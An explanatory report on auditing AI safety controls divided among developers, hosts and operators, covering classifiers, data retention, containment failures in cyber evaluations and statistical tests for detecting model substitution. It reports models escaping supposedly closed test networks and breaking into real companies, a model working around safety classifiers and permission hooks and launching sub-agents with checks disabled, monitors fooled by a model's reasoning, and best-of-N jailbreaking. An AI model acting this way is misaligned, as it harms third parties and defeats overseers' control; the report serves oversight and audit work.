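# Outside verification of safety controls on AI models run by downstream operators

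## What safety controls does a deployed AI model have, and who operates each?

Outside verification of AI safety controls means that a person or organisation independent of the companies involved checks their claims about those controls. A safety control is any measure used to prevent, detect or stop harmful behaviour by a model or harmful use of it. Some controls come from training, such as a model's tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are software or office procedures outside the model, such as filters that screen text, limits on what the model may do in other computer systems, monitoring for abuse, and a rule that an employee must approve a payment.

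These controls are often split among several companies, which makes them harder to audit than if one company held them all. The developer trains the model and sets its built-in behaviour. The host, often a cloud provider and sometimes the developer itself, runs the model on its computers and serves it to others. The operator builds or runs the product through which people use the model. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, by Neumann and Singh, describes a customer-service chatbot divided this way, where each company can generally see and control only the parts it manages. The parts can also interact. In one of the paper's constructed cases, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that he feels overwhelmed, a database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a third-party classifier labels the combination a mental health crisis, and the system files a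 formal report. This can happen even if no single part is faulty. The paper is conceptual, so it gives reasons to expect such problems but does not estimate how common they are.

### One request through four companies

For example, a bank might buy a customer-service agent from a software supplier, which is the operator. The supplier rents a model from a cloud host, and another company, the developer, trained that model. Banking rules call the supplier the bank's "third party" and call the host and developer subcontractors or "fourth parties", meaning companies that the supplier relies on and that may have no contract with the bank.

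Suppose a customer writes in the bank's app that a shop charged her £600 twice and she wants the money back. The app sends her message to the supplier's software, which puts the supplier's instructions in front of it (discuss only this bank's products, never give investment advice). The software also adds her recent transactions and a list of tools, which are functions in the bank's systems that the model may ask to use, such as looking up a payment or opening a refund. The configuration is everything that shapes the model's behaviour in a deployment besides its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It consists of instructions, tools, permissions, filters and sampling settings (which control how random the model's choice of words is).

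The bundle then goes to the host, which may filter both the bundle and the model's answer. The developer may also run classifiers at this stage, which are separate models or detectors that label content as harmful or harmless. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a two-stage system against cyber misuse in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Traffic that the probe flags as related to cybersecurity goes to a second model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

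The refund request should not trigger any of these controls. If the customer had asked how to open accounts in strangers' names, the model might well have refused because of its training alone, even with every filter off.

The model sends a request to use the refund tool. The supplier's software checks the agent's permissions and finds that a person must approve refunds above, say, £250. A bank employee approves the refund, the bank's system pays it, and the model writes a confirmation to the customer. By now all four companies may have logged some of this activity. The host or the developer may search its logs for signs of abuse and restrict the supplier's account if it finds them. For example, under the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, emails questions about suspected violations to the address on the account and may suspend access if nobody answers.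 Because the account is the supplier's, the bank could lose its agent without having received the email.

The table shows who operates each control when the host runs the model, as AWS does on its Bedrock service. "Through replies" means black-box access, in which a company can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights, filters or records.

| Control | Who sets it | Who can change it | Who can see it | Who can test it |
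|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer | Developer, with a new model version; the operator's instructions can shift the effect | Developer sees the training; everyone else sees only refusals | Developer directly; host and operator by sending requests; bank through replies |
| Developer's classifiers | Developer | Developer, perhaps together with the host | Developer and, in part, host; operator sees blocked requests | Developer, with classifiers on and off; others through replies |
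| Host's filters | Host, with some settings left to the operator | Host and operator | Host sees the filter; operator sees its own settings | Host and operator; bank through replies |
| Operator's instructions | Operator | Operator, at any time | Operator; host if it keeps or reviews prompts | Operator; bank through replies |
| Tool permissions | Operator, within the access that the bank grants | Operator and bank | Each sees its own side | Operator and bank, in a test copy of the system |
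| Human approval | Bank | Bank; also the operator if its software routes the requests | Bank and operator | Bank |
| Logging | Each company for its own logs; developer may require a minimum from the host | Each company within its contracts | Whoever holds the log | Whoever holds the log, by looking for a known request |
| Account enforcement | Host and developer | Host and developer | Host, developer and account holder | Hard for anyone outside to test without breaking the terms of use |

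The bank is responsible to its customers for the whole product, but it controls only the human approval, its own logs and its side of the tool permissions. The developer can test the model's refusals and classifiers more thoroughly than anyone else, but it may never learn that the bank is using the model to handle refunds.

### How the division changes with the platform

The table would look different on another cloud service, and sometimes for another model on the same service.

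AWS runs models from many developers on Bedrock, in accounts that its own staff own and operate. AWS states that the developers have no access to those accounts, so AWS is responsible for monitoring stored traffic for abuse. How much it monitors depends on the model. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps traffic flagged by a classifier for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS employees may read what a classifier flags. AWS shares none of this with the developer. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps no traffic for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer picks.

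It is harder to tell who runs the developer's classifiers on Bedrock. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the models for which the company requires extra safeguards, states that Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems continue to apply to all traffic, even for customers with special data terms. It also states that Anthropic's policies for these models apply on every cloud platform. But Anthropic cannot access the accounts in which AWS runs the models, so AWS presumably runs the classifiers on Anthropic's behalf. Neither company's document states who could switch the classifiers off on Bedrock or who keeps count of what they block, so an auditor would have to ask both companies.

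Microsoft's equivalent service, Foundry, divides the work differently for OpenAI's models and for Claude. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, runs the filters and monitors for abuse, and OpenAI receives no prompts or answers. For Claude, Microsoft says that Anthropic runs the model (inference) and is the data processor. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two versions available to customers. In one, Anthropic runs its service on Microsoft's computers and stores flagged content there for its own review, while the classifiers' scores go to Anthropic's systems elsewhere. The other runs entirely on Anthropic's infrastructure and is the only version that includes Fable. A supplier that moved its agent from Fable on Bedrock to Fable on Foundry would therefore shift the monitoring from its cloud company to the developer, without the bank's customers noticing.

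The same move could change what happens after a block. On most interfaces, when the classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. Foundry does not support this fallback automatically on the server side, so the supplier has to program it, and an auditor then has to check how well that was done.

These arrangements also change quickly. The April 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described the company's checks as fully automated, with no human review of customers' inputs or outputs. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that by June, customers who wanted Fable 5 had to accept a mode that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. AWS has since relabelled that mode as legacy. It says that it shares no content with developers today, and it does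 the human review itself. An auditor who relied on the spring description would have been wrong by summer about who reviewed the bank's conversations, and the reviewer had changed again by autumn.

Operators also have duties under these arrangements. AWS tells application builders that models on Bedrock have built-in safety mechanisms and that builders can add their own input screening to catch problem users or patterns early. It also tells customers to check that the developer's use policy permits their planned use, since some developers restrict uses such as automated decision-making. We cannot tell from the host's documents whether our supplier has added screening or checked the policy.

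### One set of weights sold as two products

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations it has vetted. It first sold a model this way in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, and that Opus 4.8 handled certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests made to Fable 5.

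Customers get very different cyber capabilities from the two models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, with safeguards off, has the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released. Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber tests and Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic therefore publishes no separate cyber results for Fable 5.1.

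An auditor therefore has to treat the configuration as part of the product. A test result for "the model" may describe the weights without safeguards or the version on general sale, and the two can support opposite conclusions. Anthropic says that it notes throughout the system card which of the two it tested. The wording still needs careful reading, because the summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards", while a later passage on methods describes it as having none.

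The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, also affects how a model handles harmful requests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled them better on claude.ai, its own chat site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. The supplier's agent runs under the supplier's system prompt, so a good result on claude.ai is weak evidence about the bank's chat window until someone tests the model under that prompt.

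### What zero data retention removes from view

Under zero data retention, the developer or host does not keep a customer's inputs or outputs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company retains no prompts or responses after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. Banks have reason to want this because their prompts contain account details and sometimes material that the law forbids them to share.

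When requests are not stored, real-time controls still work, because classifiers can block a request as it arrives and the model can refuse it. Controls that depend on comparing requests do not. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Each variation may look unremarkable by itself. Espionage and extortion campaigns also show up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the example of stolen customer credentials, which are hard to spot without a record of normal traffic. Human review is also impossible without stored requests. Microsoft, which lets approved customers turn off storage and human review, warned in 2025 that its detection of abuse may then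 be less accurate.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has responded to this problem by requiring at least 30 days of retention by default on its Covered Models. By 9 November 2026, that list also included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Many regulated firms found this hard to accept, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since looked for ways to monitor traffic without storing it. OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, went to early customers in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) says it looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI says customers who use it with zero retention must set up storage that they control.

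Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets the customer keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that traffic and send flags to the customer's staff. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that Anthropic consulted, describes the arrangement this way: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Anthropic chose which customers to quote on its page, and their endorsements are better evidence that banks want the scheme than that its detection works. Anthropic planned to phase in the scheme from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers get zero retention on the Fable models, though on Bedrock this lasts only until 31 December 2026.

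Wells Fargo assumes in its description that the bank is Anthropic's customer. In the four-company example the customer is the supplier, so "customer-controlled" logs might be stored in the supplier's cloud account, where the bank could not access them. Anthropic's interim offer covers customers' own internal business applications, and a product that a supplier sells to a bank does not obviously count as one. The makers of certain products built on Claude may offer the option to their own business customers, on terms they agree with Anthropic. The bank would have to ask its supplier for those terms.

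### The four claims an auditor may have to check

People use several terms loosely for this kind of checking. An evaluation measures what a model or product does under chosen conditions. An audit compares a company's claims or conduct with evidence, usually against a stated standard. A certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or procedure met a standard. Supervision is continuous examination by a public authority, such as a bank supervisor, that can order a firm to correct problems.

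*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes between a model (the trained artefact) and a system (the model inside an application, with its filters, data and interface). The bank has bought a system. The paper also grades an evaluator's access from black-box, through grey-box (a limited view of internal components), to white-box, which includes the weights and the development documents.

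The claim that "the agent is safe" has to be made more specific before anyone can check it. Companies tend to conflate four claims: a particular model is running, a particular control is present, that control works, and it stayed on throughout the period. Evidence for one of these may not be evidence for the next.

Confirming which model is running is harder than it sounds. On Foundry, the supplier can give a deployment any name, and its software sends that name with each request, so the name in a request doesn't prove which model is running. Proof of the weights would be much better evidence, but Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so an auditor could not determine from that proof alone which of the two the supplier had bought. Where fallback is active, a single conversation may also contain answers from two models.

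A company usually shows that a control is present by producing a setting. A Microsoft customer whose abuse-monitoring storage is off can look up an entry called "ContentLogging" with the value "false", and a Bedrock customer can query its retention mode. Both lookups require the supplier's credentials, so the bank sees what the supplier chooses to show. The supplier may also show the wrong setting. On Bedrock's newer interface, a customer can set retention separately for each project, and the project's setting overrides the account's. An auditor who asks only about the account could record its setting correctly even though that setting doesn't apply to the bank's traffic.

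The control has to be tested to find out whether it works. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (software checks on what an agent may do), and very occasionally launching sub-agents with permission checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, the bank would see fewer than 100 cases per million completions, but there is no particular reason to expect the same rate there, and it could be higher or lower. Somebody therefore has to test the refund limit in the supplier's product, with the supplier's permissions, instead of relying on the figure in a system card.

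An auditor needs records to confirm that a control stayed on throughout the period, because a test in March shows only what the system did in March. The settings that Microsoft and AWS let customers look up show only the current state. AWS also lets an organisation adopt a policy that stops anyone inside it from choosing any retention mode except zero. If an auditor can confirm when that policy took effect and that nobody has lifted it since, they have evidence for the whole time it has been in force. For filters, instructions and permissions, the auditor would need a history of changes and ideally a sample of past requests to compare with it. With zero retention in force, the host and developer have no past requests to provide. The supplier and the bank may have kept their own, but the auditor would then be relying on logs held by the firms under audit.

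## What has happened when developers relied on another company's controls?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google acknowledged that their models had broken into real companies' systems during safety tests. The models were told to attack made-up companies on a test network that was supposed to be closed but had a working internet connection. All four developers were using test environments from Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that tests AI models for security risks, and had trusted that those environments were closed.

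The exercises were capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a computer and find hidden information. Developers use them before release to learn how much damage a model could do if misused. For these tests, they switch off the classifiers that would normally block hacking. The closed network is then almost the only protection for people outside it, because a model told to hack something is also less likely to refuse.

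On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. As Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains, OpenAI's models reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas Anthropic's and Meta's did so through configuration errors. The Hugging Face case is relevant here mainly because it prompted Anthropic to look at its own tests.

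### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) places the incidents in Irregular's environment but doesn't say that Irregular ran the tests alone. Anthropic supplied the prompt and had the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. It says its outside partners created some evaluations and helped run them. An auditor would have to ask which company started each run and which was supposed to check the network first.

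The prompt incorrectly stated that Claude had no internet access, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular does not keep every test offline. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet too. One company could therefore have assumed that the test environment was online while the other assumed it was offline.

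Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day, involving six of the 141,006 runs it examined. The earliest dated from April, so the failure had gone unnoticed for about three months. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the connection was open. The models entered the systems of three companies. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

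The July review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The July review had covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, but an automated search had overlooked a set of transcripts that should have been included. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. This wider scan is much better evidence than the July review. But the July review also seemed thorough, at 141,006 runs, and an auditor who checked only those runs would have missed the January incident too.

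In a letter of 2 September, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not told him whether the three incidents were the only ones (Casar, 2026). He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them. Network logs record which connections a machine made, regardless of what the model wrote about them. Anthropic found the incidents in transcripts, which take far more interpretation.

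A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that network monitoring can detect unauthorized activity by models much faster. AISI had deliberately given models internet access, and some of them went beyond the systems they were allowed to attack. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model was one of those involved, the evaluation started on 25 July, monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and AISI contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. Detection took three days, compared with three months for the earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Detection should be easier still on a network meant to be closed, because any outside connection is a warning sign.

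Irregular reasonably says its monitoring was hard because the models are supposed to carry out attacks, so its logs are full of behaviour that looks like an attack. It puts the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. This explains why reviewers might miss a bad action in a transcript, but it is a weaker explanation for missing an open connection, which someone can check for without judging the model's behaviour.

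Anthropic has also changed its mind about why the models acted as they did. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now considers that reasoning biased and concedes that it made overly strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the incident that worries Anthropic most, which involved Mythos 5, because they judged from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. An auditor who relies on a model's own account of its surroundings could make the same mistake.

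A month after the first disclosure, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models in the meantime. It resumed them with a set of practices that it has asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt:

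- Tests run without internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester first has the model try to escape from the environment, under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot reach its target tends to look elsewhere.
- The prompt gives the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
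- A monitor that knows the limits watches the run, and ends it and alerts a person if the model crosses them.

The practice on prompts corrects an odd weakness in the original tests. The statement "You do not have internet access" only described the model's situation, so when it proved false, it gave the model no instruction to follow. But the network check is the one that would have stopped these incidents at the start, and Anthropic believes they would not have happened on an isolated network.

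Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the hacking incidents. The investigation initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, as well as interviews in which employees may share confidential information. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September 2026 are separate from this agreement. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic was about the use of AI in the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it is also separate from the investigation.

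Most of the public evidence still comes from the companies involved, which Casar also objected to. Anthropic had told him that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour, and he replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate that without the logs. Anthropic has since reported a test in which Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. It has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can now examine its claim for one of the incidents, but not the others.

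### Meta's and Google's tests

Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson, who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which had inadvertently given a model internet access during an evaluation. Meta had therefore assumed the same control, a closed network. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the model had instructions to attack a fictitious company and broke into a real one whose website used the same name. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cites an unnamed source who said the model made changes to the real company's internal systems.

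It is harder to establish how long Meta's failure went undetected. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague. Meta most likely learned of the problem from Irregular. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, and Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July. If so, Meta found out because Anthropic, a competitor, had searched its own transcripts.

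Google's case was the last to become public, although the test took place in May. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Irregular ran the test, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. One of the three companies had the same name as the test's fictional target. If Google learned of the incident from Irregular's notice in late July, it found out roughly two months after the test, and the public found out almost two months after that.

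Google said it had not announced the incident because Gemini had stopped itself in each case before doing further damage, so its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This explanation treats the model's training and the closed network as one control. The training may have worked, but the network had failed, and Gemini stopped only after it had entered three real companies' systems.

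A single stop may also be weak evidence that a control works. An internal research model at Anthropic stopped when it identified its target as real. Anthropic then re-ran the model from various points in the transcript, found that it carried on attacking in most of the reruns, and concluded that the original stop may have been luck. Gemini stopped three times out of three, which is more encouraging, but an auditor would want to see the same kind of reruns before accepting that the control works.

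Irregular made most of the changes after these two cases. It disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs, expanded manual review of what models do in its tests and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that Google had worked with its partner on the changes to the testing process and made sure the three companies knew what had happened.

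### What a check before the tests could have found

The problems concerned three of the four claims an auditor may have to check: that the closed network was present, that it worked and that it stayed in place. The remaining claim, about which model was running, was not at issue because the developers knew which models they had submitted and that the classifiers were off.

Someone could have checked for an internet connection by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test machine. That check needs access to Irregular's environment or its network settings. An auditor who visited only Anthropic would have found a prompt stating that there was no connection, which matched what Anthropic believed. The same would have been true at OpenAI, which says its models were also told they had no internet access. An auditor examining Meta or Google would also have needed to go to Irregular.

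Checking the target's name would have needed even less, since anyone with the name could have looked it up. Irregular normally searches for a fictional company's name to make sure that no real company or website uses it, but in this case it missed a little-known domain. Irregular now recommends doing this search before each run, because people register new domains all the time. The search is only a backup, because on a closed network it wouldn't matter whether the fictional company had a real namesake.

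The models that attacked Hugging Face got out of a network that OpenAI believed was sealed. An auditor who found the connection closed would therefore not have shown that the control worked. The auditor would also have to see what happens when a capable model tries to escape, which is harder to test beforehand because a later model may find a way out that an earlier one missed.

An auditor would need Irregular's logs and a history of changes to the network's settings to show that the network stayed closed. Irregular says it typically turns evaluations around in 48 to 72 hours and often changes the parameters between experiments, so a single inspection would soon have been out of date. An automatic connection test at the start of every run, with a saved result, would be better evidence.

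Anthropic's transcripts could also have given a warning, because the January incident was in its files for months before the April and May tests. If an outside auditor had read them in February, Irregular might have closed the connection before the later incidents. But an auditor working for Google or Meta had no right to read Anthropic's transcripts, and Irregular was the only company that worked with all four developers.

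It is still unclear how many test environments had the fault. Irregular attributes the issue to a single evaluation scenario and says that all the later disclosures concern the same underlying problem, but Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Both could be right if several scenarios shared one faulty network setting, though neither company has given that explanation. The Record reported that Irregular's published findings did not specify the total number of incidents. Irregular also published its report only after its customers had made their own announcements. This is normal for a contractor with confidential clients, but it means that outsiders could not have learned the extent of the problem from Irregular any sooner.

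### Claude on military networks

Anthropic at least had the transcripts in the test cases, but a developer may have much less when its model runs on a military network. The US military used Claude through Palantir, a company that builds data software for the armed forces. In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court over, among other things, what Anthropic could still do to the model after deployment. Anthropic told the court that it could not switch Claude off or alter it on military systems. The Pentagon argued that the company might try to do so during an operation if it objected to how the military was using the model. Both sides were trying to win a case, so their statements don't settle the question.

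An auditor could have tested much of this before the dispute began, though not with Anthropic's records alone. The list of accounts and the network's access rules determine whether Anthropic's staff could log in, and whoever runs the network holds both. Anthropic's ability to change the model depends on who approves and installs new versions, which the installation history would show. The auditor could also have asked Anthropic to try to disable a test copy while the auditor watched. A failed attempt would not prove that no other method would work, but it would be better evidence than either side's word.

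Even if Anthropic could not change a running model, it would still train the next one. A new version might refuse requests that the old one accepted, without anyone at Anthropic interfering in an operation. To detect such changes, the auditor would have to test each version before installation on tasks that resemble the military's real work. The military would have to provide those tasks.

The same separation would make it hard for Anthropic to enforce its own limits on use. The model keeps its trained refusals wherever it is deployed, but a contractual ban can be enforced only if someone builds a filter or checks the logs. If Anthropic cannot see the prompts, it cannot tell whether users are following the terms. Palantir or the military would have to show an auditor that any filter was installed and had stayed on, and the auditor would probably need a security clearance to read the evidence.

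## How can an auditor establish which model is running?

The operator of a military network can look up which version of Claude is installed on it. A bank that buys a customer-service agent usually has only the model name that the supplier's software sends with each request, and the response contains no reliable evidence of which weights produced it.

The model that is running may not be the one named. A host or supplier might substitute a cheaper model, or compress the right one by storing each weight less precisely, in 8 or 4 bits (quantization), which saves memory and computing time. It might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on other data. The developer or host might update the model and keep the old name. Some of these changes are innocent. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of a host that sends requests to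 a less busy variant when the requested model is overloaded. But even an innocent change can alter what the model refuses, so an auditor who has tested one version can't assume that the results hold for another.

The clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers, which sell access to models in countries where the developer does not. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of these services in use in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses where software sends requests for a particular model) from three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with the answers of known models. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a controlled trial, the check wrongly failed about 3% of endpoints serving the correct model, so fewer than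 one mistaken failure would be expected among the 24.

The resellers' versions also behaved differently on safety tests, and sometimes did better than the official model. On one jailbreak, Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. An auditor who tested only a reseller's endpoint would have thought the official model safer than it was.

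A bank's supplier is more likely to use AWS or Microsoft, where outright fraud is unlikely. But the first large test for undisclosed changes found some at well-known hosts.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A model picks its words partly at random, so a single answer is weak evidence of which model is running. An auditor can instead collect many answers to the same prompts and compare them, as a group, with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*.

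The auditor first chooses some prompts. In the paper's main experiments these were 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages, which the model had to continue. The auditor then collects about ten answers per prompt from the trusted reference and another ten from the endpoint, with the same sampling settings, and calculates the distance between the two sets. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

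MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

P is the reference's distribution of answers, and p and p′ are two answers drawn from it. Q, q and q′ are the same for the endpoint, and E is the average over such pairs of answers. The function k scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. In the version that worked best, k counts the positions at which both answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The first term is the average similarity within the reference's answers, the second is the same for the endpoint's, and the last is twice the average similarity between the two sets.

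Suppose two reference answers agree in 12 positions on average, and so do two endpoint answers. If the same model produced both sets, a reference answer and an endpoint answer should also agree in about 12, and the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

A distance of 6 could still be due to chance. To check, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance. The auditor repeats this about a thousand times to see how large a distance chance tends to produce. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original one. If it is below 5%, the auditor concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference, accepting that about one honest endpoint in 20 will fail by chance.

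With ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4%. The test nearly always detected a complete change of model, except between related models such as the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, where power fell to 75%.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures, while all of Microsoft's and Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI. Only two of the nine hosts had told customers about optimisations that alter a model's answers.

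These results are more than two years old and are weak evidence about the same hosts today. They also don't show what the hosts had changed. A failed test could result from compression, a watermark, a mistake in the sampling settings or a different model. In one later experiment, a host left out the space at the start of each answer, and that alone made the test flag it every time.

### Hosts that hide the switch

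Cai and colleagues tested several of the many ways a host could deceive an auditor. They found that asking a model for its name is close to useless, because a host can add an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" and models usually follow it. When the researchers asked models about their size or compression, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. Classifiers that recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing at telling a compressed model from the original.

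An auditor who required identical answers would have made the opposite error and failed every commercial host tested. Even with the randomness switched off, the answers from Llama and Gemma models on those hosts never exactly matched the answers from the same models on the researchers' own machines, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

The maximum mean discrepancy test has a different weakness. A host may evade it by sending some requests to the real model and the rest to a cheaper one. When one answer in five came from a compressed copy, the test flagged the host about as often as it would flag an honest one. On smaller models, it rarely detected 8-bit compression even when every answer came from the compressed copy. Gao and colleagues had found that the test detected 8-bit compression well, so its power evidently depends a lot on the model and the set-up.

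Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, tried to make the test more sensitive and harder to notice. Their auditor takes 100 questions from real users' conversations and sends each to the endpoint once. A trusted copy of the model, on the auditor's own machine, answers each question 100 times. The auditor scores every answer by how predictable its words are to the trusted copy, then notes where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100. If both models are the same, the endpoint's answers should be equally likely to land at any rank, so if the ranks bunch together, the models probably differ.

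The results depended heavily on what the host had changed. Averaged over every rate of dilution from none to complete, the test detected hidden jailbreak instructions 86% to 90% of the time and 4-bit compression 39% to 64% of the time. It detected 8-bit versions of two of the three models about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. This pattern suits a safety audit fairly well, since a hidden jailbreak is probably much more dangerous than mild compression.

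Newer tests seem better at detecting substitution when only some requests go to another model. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model tends to repeat the same wrong answers. In simulations, it detected 95% of cases in which 15% of requests went to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting substitution of 10% of requests with 200 queries, but its detection rate ranged from 33% to 100% depending on the models and prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that also estimates the share of requests going to the cheaper model. These results come from different models and substitutes, so they don't show which test is best.

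A host that recognises the auditor can defeat all of these tests by sending the auditor's questions to the real model and everybody else's to the cheap one. The auditor will correctly conclude that its own answers came from the real model, but will not detect the substitution for other customers. Auditors can make recognition less likely by asking ordinary-looking questions from ordinary customer accounts at irregular times. Zhu and colleagues chose real users' questions for this reason, but they had not tested their method against a host that knew how it worked.

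### Closed models and silent updates

The rank-based test needs a trusted copy of the model on the auditor's own machine. An auditor can download Llama but not Fable 5.1. When a model can't be downloaded, auditors usually use the developer's own service instead.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses that approach in a test that works on closed models. The auditor asks the model to make five simple choices, such as picking a letter, a number or a colour from a list. Models pick some options more often than others, and the most common picks differ from model to model. The auditor asks for each choice 1,000 times on the developer's service to build a reference, then 50 times on the suspect endpoint.

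For each question, a chi-squared test compares how often the two endpoints gave each answer, giving five p-values. The auditor converts each p-value into tan[π(½ − p)] and averages the results. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, while a p-value of 0.001 becomes about 318. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005, so one question can be enough to distinguish the endpoints even if the others are uninformative.

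The researchers tried this on 16 current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with each model posing as each of the others. Most of the 240 substitutions produced strong evidence. For the four models they examined in more detail, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. At the top price, an auditor could repeat it daily for a year for less than $18. But a host could easily recognise five odd questions, each repeated 50 times.

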